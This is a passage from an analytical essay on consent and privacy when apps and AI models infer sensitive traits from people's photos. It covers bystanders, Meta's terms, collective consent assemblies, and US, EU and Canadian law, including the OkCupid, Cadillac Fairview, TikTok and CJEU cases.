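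| A child | 2.2% |
| Someone else | 0.8% |

The last three rows add up to 12.6%, so no more than about one inference in eight singled out a relative, partner, child or other third person. The second row is larger and harder to interpret. It includes inferences such as one that the user "or someone close to you" had a child with a genetic condition, where the models detected signs of the condition but could not identify whose child it was. That vagueness does little to protect the family if the user has only one sibling. Much of the evidence came from calendars, contacts and location, so the shares for photos alone could be quite different.

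Of the app's inaccurate inferences that participants explained, 11.9% were true of another person. One participant wrote, "My husband has a moderately high income. I do not." This counts as an error in the study, but the app had inferred the husband's income without his consent.

Each participant had to share at least 30 contacts, for a total of at least 13,950 entries. Some will have been businesses, but most were presumably people, and the researchers passed their names and area codes to a language model. They deleted the data afterwards, and a university ethics board had approved the study. The paper's ethics section lists the groups with a stake in the research as participants, smartphone users in general, platforms and app developers, and researchers and regulators. It leaves out the people in participants' contacts and photos, although the paper notes elsewhere that sharing affects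 a user's social circle. One participant, faced with an inference about addiction recovery, worried that it might reveal who in their life was in recovery.

The company needs permission to record the flatmate's epilepsy, just as it would to record Mara's. Only the flatmate could give it, and the company has no way to ask her. It could decide to record nothing about anyone except the user, but a filter that skips other people's faces would not be enough, because the kitchen selfie shows the flatmate's medicine but not the flatmate.

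### Meta's condition for Illinois and Texas

Meta has made uploaders responsible for the bystanders in their images. Late in 2024, ESPN Quad Cities quoted new terms under which users agreed that Meta would analyse the images they shared with its AI, "including facial features". Users also agreed not to upload images of anyone they knew to live in Illinois or Texas unless they were that person's "legally authorized representative" and consented on their behalf. KPEL, a Louisiana radio station, quoted the same condition. It was still in force in July 2025, according to Malwarebytes' *Facebook wants to look at your entire camera roll* (2025), which attributed it to the two states' strict laws on biometric data.

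The wording may have changed since. Meta shortened its global AI terms in spring 2026 and cut the list of prohibited uses from 14 to eight, according to Somantix Ledger's *Meta Adjusts Global AI Terms*. The Illinois and Texas condition isn't among the changes reported in the newsletter, which is weak evidence that Meta kept it. One of the removed prohibitions barred users from sorting people by biometric data to infer their religion, politics or sexual orientation, though it may remain in regional versions of the terms.

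Taken literally, the condition leaves little room for the bystander's own agreement. If Mara's sister lives in Chicago and is happy for Mara to upload her picture, that probably doesn't make Mara her legal representative, as a parent is for a small child. The sister would have to appoint her, which people don't normally do for a holiday photo. The condition also applies only to people whom the uploader knows to live in one of the two states, so it usually excludes strangers in the background, as well as everyone from the other 48 states. It does almost nothing to obtain consent, and mainly puts the user in the wrong if someone from Illinois complains.

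Malwarebytes could not see how users could comply while also letting Meta process their whole camera roll, which would include pictures of visits to Chicago or Austin. It also quoted a Reddit user who always uninstalls Facebook and Instagram but expects Meta to analyse their face anyway, because at least one relative will still have the apps.

Meta (2025) takes a similar approach in its AI Verification Terms, which cover photos that people provide so that Meta AI can make better pictures of them. Users promise that nobody else appears in the photos, and they waive any claims under the Illinois and Texas biometric laws. Meta's *AI Disclosures* contain the same promise and waiver. The waiver covers only claims "brought by you or on your behalf", so a bystander who appears in the photos keeps her claims, but she can pursue them only if she finds out that someone uploaded her picture.

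Even account holders find it hard to prove that a company used their photos. In November 2026, Meta asked a federal judge in Illinois to dismiss a proposed class action by users who accuse it of illegally taking facial data from Facebook and Instagram to train AI. Meta argues that the plaintiffs cannot show it used their specific photos, according to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*. Someone with no account, whose face is in a cousin's photo library, would have an even harder time proving this.

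Cameras in glasses usually record bystanders, because the wearer is behind the lens. In October 2026, two Democratic senators opened an investigation into allegations that Meta's glasses capture sensitive images of users and bystanders without consent, and that Meta trains AI on them, according to Law360's *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks*. A month earlier, AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children* reported that two parents and their children had sued Meta over unreleased facial recognition software for the glasses. Meta may still rebut these allegations.

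### The tyranny of the minority

Someone who avoids other people's cameras can still be described by a model that learned from strangers. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, illustrate this with the American retailer Target. Some customers had told Target they were pregnant by using its baby shower registry. Analysts identified these women's distinctive purchases and searched other customers' records for similar ones. Target could then estimate who else was pregnant, using a pattern learned from what must have been a tiny share of its customers.

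Data from the few people who consent can be used to infer traits of the many who did not. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority", because the minority's choice is forced on the majority. The more representative the people who consent are, the less any one person's refusal protects that person. Notice cannot fix this, since the few who disclose may understand exactly what they are doing.

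Mara's emotional stability score depends on data from strangers. Kachur and colleagues trained their personality networks on volunteers, but a company could run such a network on any face, including those of people who would never fill in a personality questionnaire. The medicine box is different because the link between levetiracetam and epilepsy is in pharmacology textbooks, so a system can learn it without any patient disclosing anything.

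In this example with invented figures, a platform has 1,000,000 users, 5% of whom have a trait that most people would keep private. When the company asks users about it, 1,000 say yes, 19,000 say no, and the other 980,000 do not answer. The company trains a model on the photos and answers of the users who responded. The model flags 80% of people who have the trait (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 95% of people who do not have it unflagged (its specificity). The company then runs the model on the users who did not answer.

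| | Have the trait | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 39,200 | 46,550 | 85,750 |
| Not flagged | 9,800 | 884,450 | 894,250 |
| Total | 49,000 | 931,000 | 980,000 |

Nobody in this table told the company whether they have the trait. The company still correctly inferred it for 39,200 people who have it, and wrongly attributed it to another 46,550. For those wrongly flagged, the obvious way to correct the record is to give the company the answer they had withheld. Each volunteer also had little influence. If one had refused, the company would have trained on 19,999 answers and ended up with practically the same model.

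In the illustration, the model works as well on people who kept quiet as on those who answered. That may overstate its performance, because people who hide a trait may also leave fewer signs of it in their photos. If a classifier trained on openly gay and straight daters relies on grooming, as critics of Wang and Kosinski argued, it could do worse on gay people who take care not to look gay. With a sensitivity of only 40% for people who kept quiet, the model would correctly flag 19,600 of them, half as many as before, but it would still wrongly flag 46,550 who don't have the trait.

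### Whether people who share wrong the people they expose

Philosophers speak of privacy dependencies when information about one person reveals something about another. Munch and Mainz ask whether such dependencies limit what people may share about themselves. In one example, Peter takes a genetic test and posts online that he is predisposed to a heart disease. His identical twin Carl had learned of his own predisposition years earlier and told nobody. Carl is furious, because anyone who knows they are twins can now work out that he is predisposed too. Both can appeal to privacy, since Peter has the power to reveal things about himself and Carl has a claim that others not access his personal information without his permission.

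Munch and Mainz argue that even if Carl has a fair complaint, it does not generalise. They rely on the philosopher Renée Jorgensen Bolinger's condition that a right can justifiably impose a duty on people only if they could in principle find out the facts that determine what the duty requires. In one example, Miles tells a friend that he is worried about his brother's strange behaviour, taking care to mention nothing medical. The friend happens to have read many medical papers and infers a good deal about the brother's health. If the brother's right to privacy forbade remarks that allow such inferences, Miles would have violated it with no way of knowing, because the violation depended on his friend's medical knowledge. The same duty would also needlessly silence people whose listeners would have inferred nothing.

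Genes are an exception because Peter and his readers all know that relatives share them, and each knows that the others know. So Peter cannot claim that he didn't know.

Munch and Mainz also argue from fairness. If Miles had to answer for whatever others could infer about his brother, the brother should presumably have to answer for whatever others could infer from what he shares about himself, which would mean he had permitted all those inferences. But he can't foresee them any better than Miles can. Holding both of them responsible is unfair to both, and holding only Miles responsible is unfair to Miles. They conclude that neither should be held responsible, and that people who share information about themselves therefore do not violate the privacy of others whom it exposes.

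The 20,000 volunteers who ticked "yes" on a survey do not seem responsible when the model wrongly flags another user, because none of them could have known whom it would flag.

This argument is less convincing about group photos. Munch and Mainz defend people who share information about themselves, but a picture of Mara's boyfriend is already information about him, and Mara can see that he is in it. She can't predict everything a system would infer, but if the app's notice plainly says that it draws conclusions about people in her photos, she knows enough to think of him. Munch and Mainz reason similarly that the owner of an anonymised database can have a duty to guard against others re-identifying the people in it, because professionals know about that risk. If so, clearer notice would make Mara more answerable for the people in her photos, even though they still know nothing about the app.

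Another objection is that people who give their data to large technology companies know roughly what it is for, and a person can have a duty not to help with a bad plan without knowing its details. Munch and Mainz accept that contributing data may be wrong, but they classify it as contributing to someone else's wrongdoing rather than violating anyone's privacy. So whether the people who gave their data did anything wrong depends on whether the company did.

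The company can't use Miles's excuse, because it chose the trait, trained the model, and can measure how often the model is wrong. Munch and Mainz leave open that those who routinely exploit privacy dependencies may have a duty not to, and that people may owe it to one another to regulate them. So their argument limits what Carl can demand of Peter, but not what flagged users can demand of a platform. In the illustration, the company could ask each of the 980,000 users for permission before running the model on them. A right to refuse to be scored would protect people in a way that a right to withhold their answers did not, but it would not protect Mara's flatmate, who has no account and whom nobody would ask.

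### Deciding as a group

If individuals cannot protect themselves by refusing, perhaps the people affected should decide together. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, propose "consent assemblies", modelled on the citizens' assemblies in which randomly chosen members of the public study a question and make recommendations. Theirs is a design on paper, and they call for empirical work to test it. An assembly would work as follows:

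1. A regulator or company submits a written request that describes the data processing, the reasons for it and its likely effects.
2. A neutral body, such as a data protection authority, invites a random sample of people and draws members by lottery. It balances the group by demographics and perhaps also by attitudes to privacy.
3. Members hear from companies, lawyers, technical experts and campaigners, and question them.
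4. They deliberate about one purpose at a time, with different terms for different kinds of organisation or data if they wish.
5. They accept, accept with conditions, or reject. Only recommendations with at least 75% support go forward.

When the technology or the law changes, a new assembly with new members would meet.

In one of Kyi and colleagues' imagined cases, a start-up offers to pay several platforms for images to train a model that generates pictures. The uploaders had once agreed to "sharing data with third parties". The assembly that considers the offer includes people who have never used the platforms, because they may appear in other people's uploads. Women and racialised people also hold their own assembly. The main assembly refuses the offer because the uploaders could not have known about generative AI when they agreed. Kyi and colleagues invented this outcome, so it does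 not show how a real assembly would decide.

Unlike a consent button, the proposal gives bystanders and strangers a say, but small minorities would still have few seats. If 5% of people have the trait, as in the illustration, an assembly of 100 would have about five members with it, far too few to block a decision that needs 75%. Citizens' assemblies can have as few as 30 members, and a random group of that size would include nobody with the trait about one time in five (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). Organisers could reserve seats, but only by asking people to declare the trait. Separate assemblies, which Kyi and colleagues suggest for vulnerable groups, raise the same difficulty when people want to keep their membership of the group secret. The majority would also have some reason to be careful, because people without the trait make up most of those flagged.

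The 75% threshold is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Kyi and colleagues cite research on past citizens' assemblies in which three-quarters of the proposed policies had more than 90% agreement. That may show that deliberation helps people find common ground, but it also means that proposals rarely fail for lack of support.

Kyi and colleagues accept that collective decisions reduce individual autonomy, so they propose letting anyone who disagrees with an assembly opt out individually. To protect dissenters, the opt-out has to stop the company from scoring them as well as from using their data. Otherwise the company could still score them, as it could the 980,000 silent users. The opt-out works less well for bystanders. To leave Mara's flatmate out of the photos, the company would have to hold a measurement of the flatmate's face to recognise her, and it would still find her medicine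 on the counter.

Kyi and colleagues compare their assemblies to elections and trade unions. Those institutions can legitimately bind people who voted the other way, but they do so because they have authority over them, not because the losing side has consented. Irish assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion only advised, and the whole electorate then decided by referendum. An assembly that allowed companies to record bystanders' illnesses would also be making a rule, not obtaining the bystanders' consent. The flatmate could accept that the rule was fairly made and still never have agreed to it.

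This matters less if assemblies mainly restrict companies, since forbidding a company to record someone's illness doesn't require that person's consent. Kyi and colleagues also suggest a more modest role for assemblies, helping to set protective defaults that individuals could then change. Mara could change her settings, but her flatmate would never see them, so the default would be the flatmate's only protection.

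## What the law accepts as consent to image analysis

An official who has to decide whether Mara consented cannot find out what she was thinking when she pressed "Allow". Privacy law therefore relies on observable evidence, chiefly what the company told her and what she did in response. The United States, the European Union and Canada look for different evidence, so a tap that counts as consent in one may not count in another.

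### Notice and choice in the United States

The United States has no general federal law that requires companies to ask permission before analysing their customers' photos. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, relies mostly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Under this system of notice and choice, the American name for notice and consent, the FTC can sue a company that breaks its own privacy policy. Some states have stricter rules, such as Illinois, which requires companies to get a written release before collecting measurements of someone's face.

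One case about dating photos shows how much the law on consent protects people whose pictures are used for a purpose they never thought of. In September 2014, according to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), the chief executive of Clarifai, a facial recognition company, emailed one of the founders of OkCupid, a dating app owned by Match Group, to ask for large sets of users' photos. OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million, along with the users' demographic and location data. Clarifai paid nothing and did no work for OkCupid, and OkCupid set no limits on what it could do with the pictures. The companies were linked because OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai.

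The FTC sued for deception on 30 March 2026, more than eleven years later. OkCupid's 2014 privacy policy promised to share personal information only with service providers, business partners and companies in the same group, or to meet legal obligations, or after telling users and letting them opt out. Clarifai fitted none of these descriptions, and nobody told the users. When they asked later, OkCupid denied having released their information. The complaint's only count is for false and misleading claims, and it doesn't describe what Clarifai did with the photos. PetaPixel's *FTC Says OkCupid Shared Three Million User Photos with Facial Recognition Firm* (2026) nonetheless describes the lawsuit as being about sharing without consent, and the photos as having trained facial recognition technology.

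The two sides have agreed to settle under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026). For 20 years after a judge enters the order, the companies may not misrepresent how or why they collect, use and disclose personal information. They neither admit nor deny the allegations, pay no fine, and do not have to retrieve the photos or ask users for anything in future. The order covers OkCupid and any dating service that succeeds it, so it would not apply to Tinder's photo scan. The settlement does little more than hold the companies to their privacy promises. When the FTC announced the case, its head of consumer protection said, "The FTC enforces the privacy promises that companies make."

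The FTC's one count against OkCupid would have had no basis if OkCupid's policy had reserved the right to share photos with any company it liked. Users would have been no more likely to expect their pictures to reach a facial recognition company, but the legal test is whether the company misled them, not whether they were surprised. The FTC also treats the deceptive omission of a material fact as a violation. A company that had seen "probable epilepsy" in its test results and left it out of the description would therefore run some risk in the United States, and much more than a company that had noticed nothing.

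### Express consent in the European Union

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may not process personal data without one of six legal grounds. Consent is one of them, and a company can sometimes rely on another, such as needing the data to carry out a contract. If it relies on consent, Article 4(11) requires the consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Article 7 requires the company to be able to prove that people consented and to make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. Article 9 generally prohibits processing special category data, such as information about health or religion, and the exception that a dating app could most plausibly use is explicit consent.

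The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, summarises the conditions for consent in *Consent under GDPR* (2026) and explains them in more detail in guidelines from 2020. In one of its examples, which is similar to Mara's app, a photo-editing app asks users to turn on location tracking and accept behavioural advertising, neither of which it needs for editing photos. Because users can't use the app without agreeing, their consent is not free. Mara's consent would have the same problem if she had to let the app profile her to get help choosing pictures.

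Consent is also valid only if people can withdraw it without being penalised. In an example from the EDPB's guidelines, a lifestyle app asks for consent to collect data from the phone's motion sensor, which it does not need. When a user later withdraws her consent, the app works only in a limited way. The EDPB concludes that her consent was never valid and that the company must delete the data it collected. A fashion retailer, however, may go back to sending a customer general discounts instead of personal ones after she withdraws consent, because she loses only the extra benefit she got by agreeing. By that reasoning, a dating app could give ordinary matches to users who stop the photo analysis, but could not hide their profiles.

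Consent is "specific" when it is given for a particular purpose. A cable company that has permission to use subscribers' viewing habits to suggest films needs new consent before it lets advertisers use them. A company with several purposes should ask about each one separately, and an aim like "improving user experience" is too vague to consent to. One consent can cover many operations if they all serve the same purpose.

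This lets European law distinguish between the things Mara's app did. Her screen offered to suggest the best photos for her profile. If the system infers epilepsy while judging whether a selfie would suit the profile, it is still arguably choosing photos. If it uses that inference to decide whom she meets, it is doing something the app never asked her about. The legal question is therefore whether the purpose has changed, and making an inference doesn't automatically change it. This is close to the narrower version of the third premise, which concerns recording and using an inferred trait.

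Mara's tap on "Allow" is an adequate affirmative act, unlike silence, pre-ticked boxes and scrolling down a page, which the EDPB rejects. But explicit consent requires an express statement, for instance in an online form or a confirming email. A general "Allow" under a sentence about flattering photos is hardly a statement that the company may process data about her health. Whether a guess that she has epilepsy counts as health data is a separate dispute.

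### Whether a company must name its inferences

The EDPB's guidelines list the minimum that a person must know before her consent counts as informed:

- who is responsible for the data
- the purpose of each operation for which the company wants consent
- what type of data the company will collect and use
- that she can withdraw
- where relevant, that the company will use the data for automated decisions
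- the risks of sending the data to countries without adequate protection, if the company plans to

The list doesn't include the conclusions that the company may draw, so a company could cover every item with Mara and never mention illness. The EDPB adds that some cases call for more information, so that the person can "genuinely understand the processing operations at hand", but it doesn't say which cases.

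There are still good arguments that a company must mention the inferences it expects to make. If it records "epilepsy" and uses the record, it is using health information, so "your photos" is an incomplete description of the data it uses. The EDPB also wants each request to include enough detail for people to understand the impact of their choices. And a person cannot expressly consent to a company inferring her illnesses if its request never mentions them. These arguments support naming the category, such as health or religion. They give little support to listing every trait, and a company cannot list traits it doesn't foresee.

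The EDPB allows layered notices, in which a short first screen leads to fuller ones. But if the purpose of the analysis appears only on a deeper screen, the company will struggle to prove that the consent was informed unless it can show that the user opened that screen. Leaving out a contact address for the company's data protection officer does not invalidate the consent.

An average person must be able to understand the wording. The guidelines describe a company that shows its wording to panels of customers, asks them what they took it to mean, revises it until they find it understandable, and files the results as evidence. If everyone on a panel for Mara's app answered "it picks nice photos", that would be strong evidence that the wording fails this standard.

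### Canada's test and the shopping-mall maps

Canada's federal privacy law for businesses comes closest to making consent depend on what Mara understood. Under section 6.1, consent is valid only if it is reasonable to expect that the people an organisation deals with would understand the nature, purpose and consequences of what they are agreeing to. Canadian privacy commissioners call this meaningful consent. Under their guidelines, an organisation must generally get express consent if the information is sensitive, the practice falls outside people's reasonable expectations, or it leaves a real risk of significant harm.

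Canadian regulators consider foreseeability, but their conclusion differs from that of the argument from unforeseeability. If people would not expect a practice, the organisation has to ask them about it openly, and they may still be able to agree to it.

The leading application to images is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of the Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2020), which the federal office carried out with its counterparts in Alberta and British Columbia. It began with a photo on Reddit. In July 2018 someone posted a picture of a touch-screen directory at a Calgary mall, and the screen was displaying computer code that included "FaceEncoder" and "FaceAnalyzer". Cadillac Fairview, one of the largest owners of malls and offices in North America, had installed inconspicuous cameras behind the glass of these maps. The software did the following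 with anyone in view:

1. It found the face and held an image of it for a few milliseconds.
2. A program called FaceNet turned the image into a list of numbers describing that face, and the software then overwrote the image.
3. The software estimated the person's gender and the probability that they belonged to each of eight age groups. It gave one visitor a 54% chance of being 38 to 43 and a 33% chance of being 48 to 53.

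The company ran the software in 12 malls for two months to count visitors and estimate their ages and genders. It told the investigators that it had not needed consent because it had collected no personal information. It said that the images were deleted at once, that it had not tried to identify anyone, and that a professor it had hired had concluded that the age and gender estimates were anonymous. It also said it had obtained any consent it did need through its privacy policy, which stickers on the mall doors mentioned.

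The investigators' findings contradicted the claim of anonymity. On a disused server belonging to Cadillac Fairview's contractor, they found 5,061,324 numerical descriptions of faces, each stored with its time and place. The contractor could give no reason for keeping them and said that the person responsible for the code had left. The professor had worked from parts of the code and had not considered these records.

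The commissioners held that the images were personal information, however briefly the software kept them, and that making numerical descriptions from them was "a distinct and additional collection and use of personal information". This gives the argument's third premise some official support, because it treats processing a picture as a further act that needs its own permission. The support is narrow, because the commissioners were discussing measurements that could identify a person. They accepted that an estimate of someone's age and gender would not be personal information on its own, and that it became so here only because the contractor stored it with the measurements, the place and the time. Mara's app attaches everything it infers to her account, so its inferences could not be excluded on that ground.

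The company's policy did disclose, in loose terms, that cameras in some malls might help it predict "demographic information" about visitors. But the sentence came about 2,300 words into a 5,000-word document, and the stickers gave only "safety and security" as the reason for filming. When an investigator asked for the policy at the guest services desk of the Toronto Eaton Centre, the employee had no copy, and on a second visit printed a different document. The commissioners found that shoppers using a map could not have understood from this that software was photographing their faces and converting them into numbers to guess their age and gender. Because facial measurements are sensitive and shoppers would not reasonably expect this use of their images, the company needed express, opt-in consent.

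The commissioners suggested that the map show a message as soon as the camera detected a face, explaining the analysis and letting the visitor refuse it and still use the map. This design is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with their view that the company should get consent before capturing anyone's image, because the software needs an image of a face before it can detect the visitor and ask.

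Cadillac Fairview rejected the commissioners' findings. It had already switched the software off, and it deleted the data except for what it had to keep for legal reasons, so the commissioners closed the case as resolved. It refused to promise that it would get opt-in consent if it ever used the software again, calling the request speculative. Shoppers then tried to sue as a group. Mach (2026), in *BCCA*, reports that on 21 August 2026 British Columbia's Court of Appeal upheld the refusal to let their case proceed as a class action, observing that no damage was apparent. The courts were deciding whether a class action was suitable, so they left open whether the shoppers had consented. The lower court had declined to treat the commissioners' report as proof of the facts in it. Cadillac Fairview's lawyer still maintains that the company recorded no faces.

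### TikTok and the value of an express yes

The findings against TikTok are more relevant to Mara than the Cadillac Fairview case, in which shoppers had not pressed anything to agree. Anyone who opened a TikTok account had to expressly accept the terms and the privacy policy. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of TikTok Pte. Ltd* (2025), four Canadian privacy authorities found that this acceptance was not valid consent to tracking, profiling and personalisation.

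TikTok analysed faces and voices in uploaded videos. The authorities accepted that it had not built the system to recognise individuals. It used the results to estimate age and gender, partly to choose advertisements and recommend videos. Its privacy policy did not explain this well enough for users to understand, and the sign-up process left out some of the key information. *TikTok collected sensitive data on Canadian children, broke privacy laws* (Unpublished, 2025) quotes the authorities' report as saying that a new user "would have no reason to expect" an analysis of their facial features.

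Here regulators did not accept a deliberate tap as consent because users could not have been expected to understand what it allowed. Age and gender are much less sensitive inferences than epilepsy, and most people who post a video of themselves know that viewers can guess both. But the authorities were concerned that, less visibly, software was making the guess and TikTok was using it to choose what people saw. In the terms of the earlier dispute about descriptions, "upload a video" did not cover "let the company analyse your face to select your advertisements".

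TikTok generally disagreed with the findings but promised more prominent notices about its use of biometric information. For adults, the remedy was a clearer explanation, and the authorities did not rule out consent to face-based estimates. TikTok had no appropriate purpose for profiling children, however, and consent could not make up for that.

### The vending machines at Waterloo

A month before the TikTok report, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario issued a revised ruling on the same kind of estimate, *Privacy Complaint PX24-00001* (2025), and hardly needed to discuss consent. In February 2024, a broken snack machine at the University of Waterloo displayed an error message containing "FacialRecognition.App". Students complained that the machines had been capturing their faces without notice or consent. The ruling describes software that estimated the age and gender of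 people near the machine and recorded the estimates with each sale. The software produced an estimate at most 80% of the time.

The university argued that the camera's resolution was too low to identify anyone and that the software kept each image for only milliseconds. The commissioner's office rejected both points, partly because the software's documentation contained a sample face image of photographic quality. As a public institution, the university could collect personal information only if a statute expressly authorised it, if the information was for law enforcement, or if it was necessary for a lawful activity. Knowing a customer's age might help a vendor choose which snacks to stock, but the machine can sell them without that information, and "merely helpful" does not meet the necessity test. The office found a breach of privacy and recommended that the university examine such technology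 more carefully before buying it.

Consent is not one of those three grounds, so on this reasoning a sticker and a button would not have made the machines' collection of images lawful. Notice would not have cured the breach either, because the university had no lawful authority to collect the images and so could not have given proper notice of that authority.

The university did not know that the machines analysed faces, and its supplier apparently didn't either. The university had skipped its usual risk assessment because it thought the machines would handle only payment data. The office did not accept this as an excuse, and pointed out that the supplier's proposal had mentioned new "intelligent" machines that needed heavy foot traffic. On this view, an organisation is responsible for what it could have found out, and Dougherty takes the same view of a doctor's duty to disclose.

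### Whether Mara's tap would pass

Suppose Mara's screen mentioned only finding the best photos, but the app recorded "epilepsy" and used it to choose her matches. The three systems would probably treat her tap as follows.

| | Nobody knew that the system would infer illness | The company knew and did not tell her |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal law | No deception about epilepsy, though perhaps about why the company wanted the photos | Possibly a deceptive omission |
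| European Union | Valid for choosing photos, but not for matching her by illness | The same |
| Canada | Not valid for the inference or its use | The same |

The American row is the only one where the company's knowledge changes the result. This rule resembles Bromwich and Millum's account and has the same weakness, because a company is safer if it doesn't look at what its system produces. Ordinary acceptance of a privacy policy is consent only in Faden and Beauchamp's second sense, meaning that it satisfies a rule.

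The European conditions are closer to Dougherty's facilitative duties and to Manson and O'Neill's idea of consent as successful communication. A company cannot rely on a person's choice unless it has explained itself in language she can follow. But Dougherty thinks a breach of these duties invalidates consent only if it explains why the person agreed. In one of the EDPB's examples, by contrast, a retailer uses a single request to cover marketing emails and sharing customers' details within its group, and the consent is invalid for every customer, even one who would gladly have agreed to both. If Mara were someone who mentions her epilepsy on first dates, her consent would be valid on Dougherty's account but not under EU law. The stricter rule is easier to defend for an app than for a surgeon, because no regulator could work out what each of several million users would have done without the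 breach.

Canada's test resembles Faden and Beauchamp's because people have to understand consequences as well as the act. Millum and Bromwich require less. However, the Canadian test depends on what the intended audience could be expected to understand, whereas both philosophical accounts depend on what the individual understands. Under the Canadian test, one screen can't get valid consent from Mara's neighbour and invalid consent from Mara, but the result is sometimes wrong for a particular person. If Mara designed such systems for a living, she could authorise the scan autonomously, yet a screen that would mislead ordinary users would still fail the test. Conversely, someone who misread a screen that would inform ordinary users would count as having consented.

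Tinder's photo scan, which Tinder planned to test in Canada, would be more likely than Mara's app to get valid consent because it comes with a warning about sensitive topics. After Cadillac Fairview and TikTok, much would depend on whether that warning appears on the screen where people agree or only on a help page they would have to look for. If the scan recorded a user's illness, Tinder would have to argue that the warning's catch-all phrase, "other potentially sensitive topics", was enough to make the user understand that this could happen.

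## Whether the law protects the inferred trait itself

Suppose Mara gave valid legal consent to the photo scan, and the app then records that she probably has epilepsy. If the law treats that record as just a by-product of the photos, the company needs nothing more from her. If the law treats it as new sensitive information, the company needs her consent to that as well. The narrower version of the third premise says that a company needs separate permission to record or use traits that people want to keep private. EU case law has a close counterpart to this requirement, and so does Colorado law. Most other American law either gives people rights only after the inference exists or doesn't address the inference.

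### When a photograph counts as sensitive

In the EU, the app's conclusions about Mara are her personal data, even though she never supplied them. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in Nowak (2017) that an examiner's comments on an exam script are personal data about the candidate, because the term covers opinions and assessments as well as facts. But companies usually need explicit consent only for data in the special categories in Article 9 of the GDPR, which include ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health, sex life, sexual orientation and biometric data used to identify a person.

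Under Recital 51, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the GDPR, photographs count as biometric data only when someone processes them by technical means that make it possible to identify a unique person or confirm who they are. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft from the body that represents the member states' governments, describes these two operations. Identification compares one face with many in a database, while verification compares a face with the single record of the person someone claims to be.

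Mara's 4,000 photos therefore contain no biometric data until software measures the faces to recognise someone. An app that finds pictures of Mara by matching her face does this. The network that scores her emotional stability also measures her face, but it relates the measurements to strangers' questionnaire answers, which doesn't identify her, so the score probably isn't biometric data under this definition. If Article 9 protects any of Mara's three inferred traits, the protection must depend on what the trait is.

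### Traits that data reveal indirectly

The leading case on that question, C-184/20 (2022), came from Lithuania. Heads of publicly funded bodies there had to declare their private interests, including the name of a spouse or partner, and the Chief Ethics Commission published the declarations on its website. Article 9 doesn't list names, but a reader can usually infer a man's sexual orientation from his partner's name.

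The Court held that this was enough. Article 9 covers data that reveal a sensitive trait indirectly, through "an intellectual operation involving deduction or cross-referencing" (judgment quoted in noyb's *Text of the internal draft amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy*, 2025). According to the law firm Wiggin, the Court thought that a narrower reading would create distinctions between types of sensitive data and would not fit the GDPR as a whole. It was enough that others were likely to draw the conclusion, even if the person who published the name did not.

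In C-252/21 (2023), a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court held that collecting data about Facebook users' visits to other websites and apps can count as processing sensitive data when the visits reveal one of the protected traits. It made no difference whether the information was correct, whether Meta had wanted it, or whether it concerned the user or someone else. The Court also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, Article 9 applies to the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive.

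The facts of C-21/23 (2024) come closest to Mara's medicine box. A German pharmacist sold pharmacy-only, non-prescription medicines through Amazon, and a competitor sued. The Court held that the details customers entered when ordering were health data. It was enough that the medicines were intended for those customers "with a certain degree of probability", even if the pharmacist couldn't be certain. If a medicine was for someone else, the order might reveal information about that person's health instead.

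If the app records "probable epilepsy" because it detected levetiracetam on a kitchen counter, it makes much the same deduction as someone who reads a pharmacy order. On this reasoning, the record is health data about Mara even if the medicine belongs to her flatmate. Mainz thought that a false belief could not violate anyone's privacy. The Court avoids the issue by protecting people from the processing, whatever the result. If the flatmate is identifiable, perhaps because she lives at Mara's address, the company also holds health data about her.

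The break-up is harder to classify. Relationship status is not on the Article 9 list, so the GDPR does not treat "recently separated" as sensitive in itself. But the evidence for it is several hundred photos of Mara with a boyfriend, which indicate her sexual orientation as clearly as a partner's name does. The law therefore gives extra protection to her orientation, which she has presumably already told the dating app by choosing whom she wants to meet, but not to the break-up, which she might want to hide.

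The emotional stability score is probably outside Article 9 as well. Health data include data about mental health, but a personality trait is not an illness, and many healthy people worry a lot. A company that presented a low score as a sign of an anxiety disorder would find it harder to argue that the score is not health data.

### Whether every photo becomes sensitive

If indirect revelation is enough, almost every photo is sensitive. Skin colour suggests ethnic origin, glasses suggest poor eyesight, and a christening suggests religion. Under the rule on mixed collections, one christening photo would bring all 4,000 of Mara's pictures under Article 9. A company that prints or backs up holiday photos would then need its customers' explicit consent to process data about their health, religion and sexuality. Most customers would agree to that request without reading it, and would then be even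 less likely to read one that mattered.

Companies and some policy specialists make this objection. The think tank CIPL's *Simplification that Delivers* (2026) argues that reading the category too broadly does not protect people better and diverts limited compliance resources from "the risks that actually matter to individuals". noyb calls it understandable that companies struggle to separate sensitive from ordinary data, but replies that the people who most need protection are often those who hide a trait, which others can learn only by deduction.

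One way to narrow the rule is to ask what the company does with the picture, as the EDPB did in its 2020 guidelines on video cameras. Under those guidelines, footage of someone in a wheelchair or wearing glasses is not sensitive in itself, but it becomes so if the operator processes it to deduce something in a special category. But the Court later held in the Meta case that the company's aim does not matter. That makes sense for a vision-language model, because a developer who prompts it only about "lifestyle" may get "probable epilepsy" in the output.

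A workable test for sensitive data would depend on what the system produces, whether or not anyone wanted that result. Printing a selfie produces no conclusion about illness, whereas Mara's app produces one and saves it. This test is consistent with the Meta judgment, because the company's intentions don't matter, and it would not cover most ordinary handling of photos. However, it doesn't follow from the three judgments. None of them concerned photographs, and in the Lithuanian case publishing a name was enough even though the commission deduced nothing. A court that took that case literally could still hold that a photo library is sensitive as soon as a company has it.

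### The Digital Omnibus

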